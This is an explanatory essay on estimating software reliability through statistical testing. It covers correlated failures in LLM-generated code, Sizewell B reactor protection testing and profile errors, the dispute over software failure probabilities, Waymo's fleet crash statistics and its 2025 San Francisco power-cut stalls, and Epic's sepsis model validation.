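Researchers can compare generated code more closely with the older experiments because they can run the programs and see exactly where they fail. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents. Using 23 models and three programming languages, they obtained 69 programs, and 48 passed the 200 entry tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. They traced many of the joint failures to parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous.

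Voting nevertheless reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed in the million tests. This is strong evidence that diversity can help on this task, but the average improvement was about threefold, compared with tenfold for the students' programs.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered a much wider range of tasks, using 12 models, 224 programming problems and five languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then counted a program as correct if it passed all the remaining tests for its problem. On average, 88% of single programs were correct. Voting among five programs raised this to 91%, and that gain was 44% of what independent failures would have given.

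When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible improvement. The programs differed because the model's output is partly random, but they tended to contain the same faults. Asking one model repeatedly is therefore better than running one program repeatedly, but worse than asking different models. Changing the wording of the request made little difference. The best pair of models was correct 97% of the time, less than the 98% its stronger member achieved alone.

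The findings conflict on whether better models share more errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, while Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their sample failed in more distinctive ways. The tasks and measures differ, which may explain the conflict. Mistakes in an answer key could also contribute to Kim and colleagues' result, since good models would then give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. Nogueira and colleagues did not include the largest models, so their finding may not hold for the strongest systems of 2026.

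Engineers cannot tell from separate accuracy scores how much a second model improves reliability. Two models that each fail on 1% of inputs might never fail together, or might fail together on the full 1%. Multiplying their error rates gives one in 10,000, which is right only if their failures are independent. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that, for conventional software too, engineers have to measure the reliability of the combined system. For a pair of models, this means running both on the same inputs, drawn from the intended use, and counting how often they fail together.

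## The Sizewell B reactor protection software: sampling demands instead of units

Testing software on samples of its intended use works best when engineers know that use well. At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in eastern England, a computer monitors the reactor's temperature, pressure and other measurements, and shuts the reactor down if any of them leave the safe range. The events that require a shutdown, called demands, are rare, but engineers can list and simulate them. Bishop and Povyakalo report that the final version of the software was tested on 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim, with 99% confidence, that it would fail on at most one demand in 1,000.

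The computer system has four channels, so that one broken part cannot disable it, but all four run identical copies of the software. As on Ariane 5, a software fault could therefore stop every channel at once. Sizewell B also has a secondary system that contains no computer. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of an official British study group, gives the targets as one failure in 1,000 demands for the computer system and one in 10,000 for the secondary system. Multiplied together, these give the requirement for the whole protection system, one failure in ten million demands. That calculation assumes the two systems fail independently, but the study group preferred to justify backups of this kind by their simplicity, since a very simple system may plausibly be free of some kinds of design fault.

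The software had about 100,000 lines of code, and some specialists doubted that anyone could rely on it. Hansard (1993), the record of the British Parliament, mentions an open letter on the subject from the British Computer Society. The Independent quoted Brian Wichmann, acting chairman of a group on safety-critical software, as calling the situation unsatisfactory. A manager at the station replied that the overall safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly. A target of one failure in 1,000 demands allows for imperfect software, and engineers can test whether the software meets it without proving every line correct.

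### From a run of successes to a bound

Suppose the software's probability of failure on demand is *q*. It handles one demand correctly with probability 1 − q, and N independent demands in a row with probability (1 − q)^N. The larger *q* is, the less likely a long run of successes becomes. Testers choose a small probability α, which is 1% for a confidence level of 99%, and find the value of *q* at which a run without failures would have exactly that probability:

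(1 − q)^N = α

The solution is q = 1 − α^(1/N), which is very close to ln(1/α) / N when the number of tests is large (ln is the natural logarithm). Here q is the confidence bound, the highest failure probability still compatible with the results at the chosen confidence level. At 99% confidence, ln(1/α) is about 4.6, so a claim of one failure in 1,000 needs about 4,600 tests without a failure. With 5,000 such tests the bound is 0.00092, slightly below the Sizewell B target.

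The 99% describes the test procedure. Software that fails on exactly one demand in 1,000 would pass all 4,600 tests about one time in a hundred. The 99% is not the probability that this software meets the target, because that probability also depends on how good the software was likely to be before testing.

In acceptance sampling terms, this test is a plan with a sample of about 4,600 demands and no failures allowed. It sets the consumer's risk at 1%, compared with the 10% that Dodge and Romig accepted. The producer's risk is high. Software that fails on one demand in 10,000, ten times better than the target, still has a 37% chance of failing the test. Software has to be about 100 times better than the target to pass 95% of the time.

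Littlewood and colleagues note that each test on the Sizewell B equipment took about five minutes on average. At that speed, the cost of a stronger claim rises quickly:

| Claimed probability of failure on demand | Tests needed at 95% confidence | Tests needed at 99% confidence | Running time at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 1.6 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 16 days |
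| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 160 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 4.4 years |

The study group thought testers might be able to demonstrate a failure rate of one in 10,000 demands at considerable expense, but not rates orders of magnitude lower. This limit is far more serious for driverless cars.

### Why a reactor trip system suits the method

The safety standard IEC 61508 lists five conditions for using the formula. One is that testers run more than 100 tests. The other four are harder to meet, but a reactor trip system can meet them more easily than most software can.

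The tests must follow the same distribution as real demands. Engineers begin with the events that can cause an emergency, such as a loss of coolant or the failure of a pump or control rod. They estimate how often each event happens and simulate how the plant's measurements would change afterwards. They already need much of this information for a power station's risk assessment. In a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), researchers took demand scenarios from a test reactor's existing risk assessment and simulated the physics of each one. They then fed the resulting signals to the protection system and recorded whether it tripped.

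Test runs must also be independent of one another. Operators normally reset the protection system after a trip, so the software starts each demand from the same state. Resetting also lets testers run demands one after another without waiting for the intervals between real ones. If real demands came once a year, 4,600 of them would take 4,600 years. Bishop and Povyakalo add that this shortcut is valid only if the software's response does not depend on how long it has been running since the last reset.

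Testers must detect every failure. The oracle, the rule for judging each test result, is simple here because every simulated emergency should make the system trip. But it detects only failures to trip. A system that tripped constantly would pass all 5,000 tests, so Sizewell B needed a separate limit on trips without cause. An oracle takes more work when the right response is not a yes or no. *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes how the energy company EDF tested a new controller for steam pressure valves. The testers compared its behaviour with that of a model controller and of the old controller it was replacing.

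Finally, the software must not fail in any of the tests. If it does, engineers correct it and start again from zero, since the earlier successes were with the old version. Kuball describes a device that should raise an alarm when a measured strain changes too much within seven seconds. In more than 3,000 random tests, it missed some changes just beyond the limit. An undocumented feature rounded the time interval down to the nearest five seconds. EDF's engineers changed the settings and ran a new set of tests, which produced no failures.

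### When the profile is wrong

Matching the operational profile is the hardest condition to check because it concerns future events. In another of Kuball's examples, testers of motor protection relays gave four kinds of electrical fault equal weight, which looks more like a working assumption than a measurement of how often each fault occurs.

In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) calculate how much a wrong profile matters. They divide demands into classes, such as pump failures and losses of coolant. Class *i* makes up a share p_i of real demands, and testers run n_i tests in it without a failure. If the software fails on a share q_i of the demands in that class, its overall probability of failure on demand is the sum of p_i × q_i over all classes.

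The tests limit all the q_i together, because the probability of seeing no failure in any class must be at least α. A slightly pessimistic approximation turns this into a simple inequality:

n_1 × q_1 + n_2 × q_2 + … ≤ ln(1/α)

The right-hand side works like a budget. To find the worst case, imagine spending it to make the software as unreliable as possible without the tests revealing the problem. Raising q_i costs n_i per unit and adds p_i per unit to the overall failure probability. The most damaging choice is to spend everything on the class where p_i is largest compared with n_i, meaning the class that testers neglected most relative to its real use. The bound is therefore:

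confidence bound = (largest p_i / n_i) × ln(1/α)

If the test profile is correct, p_i / n_i equals 1/N in every class, and the formula gives the same bound as before.

Bishop and Povyakalo's example has 3,000 tests in five classes at 95% confidence, where ln(1/α) is about 3. Only six of the tests are in class 3, because the testers expected it to make up 0.2% of demands. Suppose that its real share is 10.2%, and that class 5 is correspondingly less common:

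| Class | Tests | Expected share of demands | Real share of demands | (p_i / n_i) × ln(1/α) for the real share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 0.001 |
| 2 | 540 | 18.0% | 18.0% | 0.001 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 0.051 |
| 4 | 720 | 24.0% | 24.0% | 0.001 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 0.0008 |

The bound on the failure probability was 0.001 for the expected profile. For the real profile, the approximation gives 0.051 and the exact calculation gives 0.040, or one failure in 25 demands. Six successes in a row rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure probabilities above 39%. A 39% failure probability in class 3 adds 0.0008 to the total if that class makes up 0.2% of demands, as expected, but 0.040 if it makes up 10.2%, as in the real profile.

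The software and the test results have not changed, but fewer of the tests are relevant to the new profile. In the approximation, the 3,000 tests provide as much evidence about the new profile as 59 tests drawn from it would. Statisticians call 59 the effective sample size.

Running more tests from the old profile is a very inefficient remedy, because only one in 500 falls into class 3. Adding tests to that class directly works much better:

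| Tests run | Tests in class 3 | Bound if class 3 makes up 10.2% of demands |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 from the old profile | 6 | 0.040 |
| 30,000 from the old profile | 60 | 0.005 |
| 153,000 from the old profile | 306 | 0.001 |
| 3,000 from the old profile, plus 300 in class 3 | 306 | 0.001 |

Coverage, meaning which operating conditions the tests include, now limits the claim. Three hundred well-chosen tests provide as much evidence as 150,000 drawn from the wrong operating profile.

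Bishop and Povyakalo give a slightly worse figure for the 3,300 tests, about 0.002, because they allow for any one class to gain ten percentage points. Once class 3 has 306 tests, the worst case is a shift toward class 1, which has 234 tests and whose share would rise from 7.8% to 17.8%. Adding 300 tests to every class, 1,500 in all, restores the original bound of 0.001 even if any one class gains ten points.

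Guarding against small errors in the profile takes few extra tests. A claim of one failure in 1,000 demands needs about 4,600 tests at 99% confidence. If a system has 50 very rare classes of demand, running at least five tests in each adds no more than 250. This protects the claim as long as none of these classes makes up more than about 0.1% of real demands. Testers who know nothing about the frequencies would have to run about 4,600 tests in every class, or 230,000 for 50 classes, to make the same claim whatever the profile turns out to be.

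Even then, testers need a complete list of classes. If they leave one out, its n_i is zero and the tests can't rule out that the software fails on every demand in it, so the bound can be no lower than that class's share of real demands. On Ariane 5, the missing class was the rocket's own trajectory, which applied to every flight. The calculation also assumes that the tests within each class resemble the real demands in it. A class called "pump failure" may contain fast and slow failures, and testers can get that mixture wrong too.

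### The dispute over failure probabilities

Some engineers reject the idea of a failure probability for software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that uncertainty remains even if engineers decline to put a number on it. The critics usually want better development practices instead, but showing that one set of practices is safer than another means showing that it leads to fewer accidents, which is itself a claim about probabilities. Littlewood and Strigini consider a calculation's result useful even if it gives little reason for confidence in a system before it enters service.

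They also acknowledged a limit of their approach. Faster computers let testers simulate many more demands, so the number of tests matters less than it did, and doubts about whether the test equipment and the oracle are correct matter more.

The reply did not settle the argument. In a 2015 mailing-list discussion, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Tudor wanted the whole subject removed from IEC 61508 and blamed this way of thinking for holding back the British nuclear industry. The zero-failure formula treats tests as a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with the same chance of failure each time. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) argues at length that most software does not behave like this, because it stores information from earlier runs and its surroundings keep changing.

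Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that counts its runs in a 16-bit counter and fails when the counter returns to zero, so it would work correctly 65,535 times and then fail on the next run. Another of their example programs cannot handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. They accept that the formula may suit a simple safety interlock that stores nothing between runs.

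In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) call the leap-year case a textbook sampling mistake, because the tests should have included all the dates on which the program would run. They agree that a Bernoulli process is not always a suitable model, but point out that statisticians have long had other models for software that stores information. They find the Bernoulli model reasonable for reactor protection because demands are far apart and the chance of failure is likely to stay roughly constant. In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) similarly argues that the critics' examples don't meet the conditions for using the model.

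This answer is mathematically sound, but the counter is a more serious problem than the answer suggests, even for a reactor. Suppose the protection software had a counter that advanced once a second after each reset and returned to zero after about 18 hours. A tester who reset the system before each five-minute test would never reach that point, so 5,000 successful tests would not show whether the software handles it correctly. Testers can solve the problem by treating the time since the last reset as part of the input and varying it, but they have to think of this themselves, because neither the formula nor the test results would show that it is needed.

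Daniels and Tudor raise the same difficulty about copies. Statistically, a million copies that each run for an hour count the same as one copy that runs for a million hours, but they point out that the million short runs give no assurance that the software will work for two hours. The copies get through many inputs quickly, but they all leave long periods of running untested.

Instead of statistics, Daniels and Tudor recommend mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, with tests and simulation where needed. Tudor's company makes a tool for such proofs. Daniels and Tudor also cite the record of airliners. In nearly 30 years of strict development standards, investigators have not attributed any fatal loss to software failing to carry out its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is also a statistical argument, and a loosely stated one. It also relies on experience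 that a new system does not yet have. Proving that a program meets its specification also doesn't show that the specification is right. Daniels and Tudor note that in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software carried out its requirements correctly, but the requirements were unsafe.

British regulators now rely more on statistical tests, although they still combine them with other evidence. In 1998 Littlewood and colleagues reported that the nuclear inspectorate did not yet regard numbers from such tests as definitive and put most weight on the quality of the engineering. For the next reactor design, EDF and its partner AREVA proposed 5,000 tests on the real equipment, with 50,000 on a simulator as a possible research project. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures* called for 50,000 tests, along with an analysis of the program code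 and a check of the compiler that translates it for the machine. EDF's 2017 plan for the Hinkley Point C power station, quoted in the University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*, adopted that number for the final software. If none of the 50,000 tests fails, the upper bound on the probability of failure per demand, at 99% confidence, will be just under one in 10,000, provided the simulated emergencies occur in the same proportions as real ones.

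## Driverless cars: pooling miles across a fleet and covering road conditions

If 1,000 people each drive 1,000 miles without a crash, an insurer learns little about any one of them, because some are better drivers than others. If 1,000 driverless cars with identical software do the same, all million miles are evidence about the same driver. Extra copies of a program add information only when they get different inputs, and a fleet in traffic encounters new inputs far faster than a single car could. Companies therefore pool the miles of all their cars into one estimate.

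### How many miles would be enough?

American drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their own rate was no higher. They used the same zero-failure formula as the Sizewell B tests, with miles in place of demands and the human death rate per mile as the bound. The number of miles needed, n, is:

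n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

One car averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about 1,250 years to cover that distance, while a hundred identical cars would need 12.5 years.

As at Sizewell B, a product much better than the target can still fail the test. A car ten times as safe as human drivers would fail about one time in four.

Once a death occurs, the formula no longer applies, and testers must estimate the rate from the number of deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate accurate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so testers would need fewer than four million miles without an injury to show that the cars match the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove the cars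 safe enough, in terms of deaths and injuries, by test-driving alone before putting them on sale.

### What a clean record predicts

A confidence bound limits the failure rate, but passengers may care more about how long a clean record is likely to last. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini calculated this for a system that has run for a time t0 without failing. If its failure rate is λ, it survives a further time t with probability e^(−λt). Nobody knows λ, so they averaged over all its possible values, giving each value a weight according to how well it explains the clean record. For an observer who starts with no knowledge, and so treats every failure rate as equally likely, the answer is simple:

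chance of surviving a further t = t0 / (t0 + t)

After 275 million miles without a death, an observer with no other information should therefore put the chance of at least one death in the next 275 million miles at 50%. The chance of no deaths in the next 31 million miles is about 90%.

An observer who already has good reason to trust the system can be more optimistic, but most of that optimism comes from the earlier belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours but will test it for only a thousand. To conclude that the odds are even, the observer must in effect believe it before the test begins.

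In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made a similar argument about testing time. They considered an aircraft system that should fail on no more than one ten-hour flight in a billion. At that rate, testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

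Human drivers cause one death in about 3.7 million hours of driving at an average of 25 miles an hour, roughly 2,700 times the failure rate in Butler and Finelli's example. A large fleet can drive that many hours in a few months, so pooling miles is far more useful for cars than for aircraft.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now has such a fleet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in five American urban areas. Three months earlier, they had driven just over 220 million, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). At about 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet covers RAND's distance in less than a year and a half.

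Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same counties. It takes the human figures from police reports and mileage records, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. The weighting matches the human figures to Waymo's operational profile by location, but not by time of day, because the records of human mileage are annual averages.

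Over the same distance, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, 82% fewer in which an airbag opened, and 82% fewer with any injury. That works out to about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and about 183 injury crashes where they would have had 1,024. The comparison counts every crash, regardless of who was at fault.

Waymo calculates its confidence intervals by treating crashes as a Poisson process, which assumes they occur independently at a steady average rate. For three serious crashes, this method gives a 95% interval of 0.6 to 8.8 for the expected number. Waymo's serious crash rate is therefore 85% to 99% lower than the human rate. For all injury crashes, the reduction is 79% to 85%.

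These intervals allow only for chance. Many people never report a crash, so Waymo raises the human figure for injuries, assuming that police hear of only 68% of them. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%, which is outside the interval. The adjustment doesn't affect the comparison of serious crashes, where the gap is so large that it would remain even if the human figures were quite inaccurate.

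The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made its own comparison, using only crashes that a driver would normally report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, based on about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate those companies' crash rates.

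Waymo does not yet report deaths separately, because it has driven too few miles for a statistical comparison. That agrees with RAND's calculation that 271 million miles would be slightly too few even if none had involved a death.

### Cities, roads and software versions

The total gives a strong result for the five areas together, but much weaker ones for some of them separately. The expected crashes in this table come from Waymo's rates for human drivers, and the last column gives the upper end of the 95% interval:

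| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes | Highest plausible rate, relative to human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 33 | 2 | about 20% |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 | about 60% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | about 40% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | about 100% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | about 190% |
| All five | 271.3 | 58 | 3 | about 15% |

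Waymo correctly lists a 100% reduction for Atlanta, but cars no safer than human drivers would have had a 15% chance of the same clean record there. To draw a stronger conclusion about Atlanta, Waymo has to assume that its cars drive as well there as in Phoenix. That assumption is reasonable because the software is the same, but the streets and the other drivers are different. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where IIHS had little data.

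The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A different mix of traffic would therefore change the overall percentage even if the cars drove the same way. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles, and none of the five areas has much snow.

Pooling also assumes that the same software drove all the miles, but Waymo keeps changing its software. At Sizewell B, engineers who corrected the software would have had to restart their count from zero. Waymo adds up the miles from all its releases, and points out that researchers studying automatic braking similarly combine systems from several manufacturers. This is a sensible way to measure the cars' effect on road safety so far, but the current release may be better or worse than the average of its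 predecessors.

If Waymo issued a new release every month, each would drive about 17 million miles at the fleet's present pace. Human drivers would have three or four serious crashes over that distance, so even a month with none would be barely enough evidence that the release was as safe as a human driver. A month would be ample for comparing crashes that cause any injury, since human drivers would have about 64. Waymo therefore relies on separate tests to approve each release, and uses the mileage record afterwards to check that the approval process works.

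Littlewood and Strigini warned that a correction can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the system could become. A correction may also fail to work. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. It had finished installing the correction on 17 November. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that a year later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, began examining whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the installation. The fleet drove many more miles in that year than before, so the count alone does not show whether the rate per mile fell.

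### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. In some cases, though, the car first sends a request to a remote employee to confirm its interpretation of the situation, and waits for the answer.

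The cars managed well at first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. As the power cut continued into the evening, more and more cars sent confirmation requests at once, and the remote staff fell behind. Cars waiting for an answer stood still at intersections and in traffic lanes, adding to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

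Waymo later told the state regulator that its cars had stopped 1,593 times. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that each of these stops lasted at least two minutes. Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so many of them stopped more than once. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. City staff called the company's emergency line 31 times, and one caller waited 53 minutes for an answer.

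The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, records that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One stalled car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo eventually suspended its service and brought the cars back to their depots in groups.

A calculation with invented figures shows how quickly a system like this can jam. If 70 assistants need two minutes for each request, they can answer 35 a minute. When 800 cars each drive for 40 minutes between requests, about 19 requests arrive every minute, and no car waits long. If the cars drive for only ten minutes between requests, the assistants can keep at most 350 of them moving, so at least 450 are standing still at any time.

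Testing one car at dark traffic signals would never have revealed this problem, because a single car that asks for help gets an answer at once. The fault appeared only when many cars needed help at the same time. This is an exception to the rule that more copies add no information. When copies share a limited resource, the number in use is one of the operating conditions, so testers have to vary it, which they could do by simulating the whole fleet.

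Waymo's safety comparison also leaves out most of the stoppages, because it counts crashes. A car that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything does not change Waymo's crash rate, however serious the delay.

After the power cut, Waymo changed its software so that the company can send every car an alert about a regional outage, and the cars can then cross dark intersections without first requesting confirmation. This removes the queue of requests, but one mistaken alert could cause errors across the whole fleet at once.

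### Why shared conditions raise the variance

A power cut affects many cars at once, so it is a common-cause failure, like the software error that stopped both navigation units on Ariane 5. Such events change how failures are distributed over time, but they need not raise the average number of failures.

Suppose each of N cars has a probability p of stalling on any given day. The expected number of stalled cars is N × p, whether or not the cars stall for the same reason. If they stall independently, the variance of the daily number, a measure of its spread around that average, is N × p × (1 − p). If one shared cause stops either every car or none, the variance is N² × p × (1 − p), which is N times as large.

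Most real cases fall between these extremes. Let P be the probability of stalling that a particular day's conditions give to every car, and suppose that on any one day the cars stall independently with that probability. The variance then has two parts:

variance = N × mean of P(1 − P) + N² × variance of P

The first part is the ordinary variation between cars. The second comes from differences between days, and it grows with the square of the fleet's size. Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs has the same structure, with hard inputs in place of bad days.

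As an example, suppose that half the fleet stalls on one day in 1,000, and that on all other days each car has a 0.05% chance of stalling. Averaged over all days, the chance is about 0.1%. This table compares the fleet with one whose cars stall independently at the same average rate. It uses the standard deviation, the square root of the variance:

| Cars in the fleet | Average number stalled per day | Standard deviation if cars stall independently | Standard deviation with one bad day in 1,000 |
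|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3 | 158 |

City services can cope with ten stalled cars a day. Five a day for years and then 5,000 in one afternoon would be much harder to handle, even though the long-run average is the same.

Shared conditions also limit how much a company can learn from a larger fleet. If 10,000 cars drive for a year, they complete 3.65 million car-days, but there is a 69% chance that none of the 365 days is a bad one. In that case, the company would estimate the stalling rate at 0.05%, half its true value, with a very narrow confidence interval. If 1,000 cars drive for ten years, the number of car-days is the same, but the chance of missing every bad day is under 3%. For rare events that affect a whole city, the effective sample size depends on the number of separate days and places, and adding cars hardly changes it.

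Waymo's Poisson intervals leave out this second part of the variance. The error is probably small for crashes, since most involve one robotaxi and have local causes. It would be large for stoppages, because nearly 1,600 of them came from one power cut and so amount to little more than a single observation about power cuts in general.

### Where the cars may drive

A company can reduce these risks by restricting where and when its cars drive. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain, which may specify certain streets, a maximum speed and kinds of weather. IIHS classifies Waymo's cars as Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, which means they need no human supervision under certain conditions. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person can, but no such car exists.

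The operational design domain defines the population that the test miles should represent. A robotaxi company can also restrict that domain, for example by keeping its cars off the road when it snows if they have driven too little in snow. Reactor engineers don't have this option, because they can't choose which emergencies will occur.

Regulators can narrow the domain too. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. The department said three cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a police car holding back traffic. Within days Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports the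 company's explanation of the first, that a car might in unusual circumstances enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from this fault.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's cars. The regulator did not need to identify which cars had the fault, because all of them ran the same software. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) counts 11 known entries into closed lanes. Those 11 events were enough to recall the whole fleet, but calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how often the cars had come to a closed lane and stayed out of it. Waymo had no final fix when it filed the recall, so it kept the cars off freeways in the meantime.

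Narrowing the domain works only if the car can detect that it is about to leave the domain. The software can reject a trip that uses a freeway before the trip starts, but a power cut in the city can begin with a passenger already on board. The software therefore needs a safe way to stop the car even in conditions that the domain excludes.

### Covering combinations of conditions

Testers want to know whether they have tried all the relevant conditions within the domain. Suppose they describe each driving situation by ten conditions: road type, speed limit, weather, light, road surface, traffic density, traffic signals, road works, pedestrians or cyclists, and emergency vehicles. If each can take five values, there are 5^10, or about 9.8 million, combinations. If Waymo's 271.3 million miles were spread evenly, each combination would get about 28 miles. In practice, most miles fall into a few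 common combinations, and many rare ones get none.

Combinatorial testing makes the task manageable by covering every *pair* of values at least once. The reasoning behind it is that many faults need only one or two particular conditions, such as rain and darkness, and appear whatever the other conditions are. A small example has three conditions with two values each, which make eight combinations. Four tests include every pair:

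| Test | Road surface | Light | Traffic signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | day | working |
| 2 | dry | night | dark |
| 3 | wet | day | dark |
| 4 | wet | night | working |

Every pair of columns contains all four combinations of values. But no test combines a wet road, night and dark traffic signals, so the tests would miss a fault that occurs only under all three conditions.

Ten conditions with five values each can be paired in 45 ways, and each pair of conditions has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, one for each pair of conditions, so testers need at least 1,125 / 45 = 25 tests. They need somewhat more for ten conditions, because 25 tests can cover every two-condition combination for at most six five-valued conditions, but a well-designed set has fewer than 50. Covering every combination of values for any three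 conditions takes at least 125 tests.

This method needs fifty tests instead of 9.8 million, which makes it a good way to look for faults. It does not produce a failure rate, because the tests aren't weighted by how often each situation occurs. A car that fails one of the four tests in the small example does not have a 25% failure rate in use, because the failing situation might arise on one trip in ten or one in 100,000. Passing every test doesn't give a rate either. At 95% confidence, one success in a situation rules out only failure probabilities above 95%, and "rain" or "road works" includes thousands of different scenes.

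To turn coverage into a failure rate, testers would have to estimate how common each situation is and run many tests in it, as Bishop and Povyakalo did for classes of reactor emergency. That is possible for a few dozen broad classes but not for millions of combinations. Companies can instead use mileage to estimate the failure rate in common conditions and designed tests to look for faults in rare ones. Neither the mileage nor a handful of designed tests gives a useful bound on the failure rate in a rare condition.

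Coverage also depends on which conditions the testers listed. Robotaxi testers before December 2025 would probably have included dark traffic signals, and the cars would probably have passed. But the condition that mattered in San Francisco was how many other cars were requesting help at the same time, which a list of conditions around a single car would not include.

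## A sepsis warning model in many hospitals: when the site is the sampling unit

Testers who can't list every condition that matters can instead sample the places where those conditions occur, which for medical software are hospitals. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic patient records, offers a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every 15 or 20 minutes, the model uses a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, and it alerts staff if the score reaches a threshold their hospital has chosen. The first version, released in 2018, used the same fixed formula everywhere. Hundreds of hospitals therefore ran identical copies, but the model's accuracy varied widely between them.

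### The 2021 test at Michigan

Epic developed the first version on 405,000 hospital stays and emergency visits. It reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1.

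In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published what they called the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis model. They examined about 38,500 stays by more than 27,000 adults at the university's hospitals in 2018 and 2019, and sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the AUROC was only 0.63 and that, at the hospital's threshold, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases even though it raised alerts on 18% of all patients. Only 12% of those alerts were correct, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

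Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning that should come before real use. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, also reports Epic's point that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might have missed. Raising the threshold would have reduced false alarms but made the model miss even more cases. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

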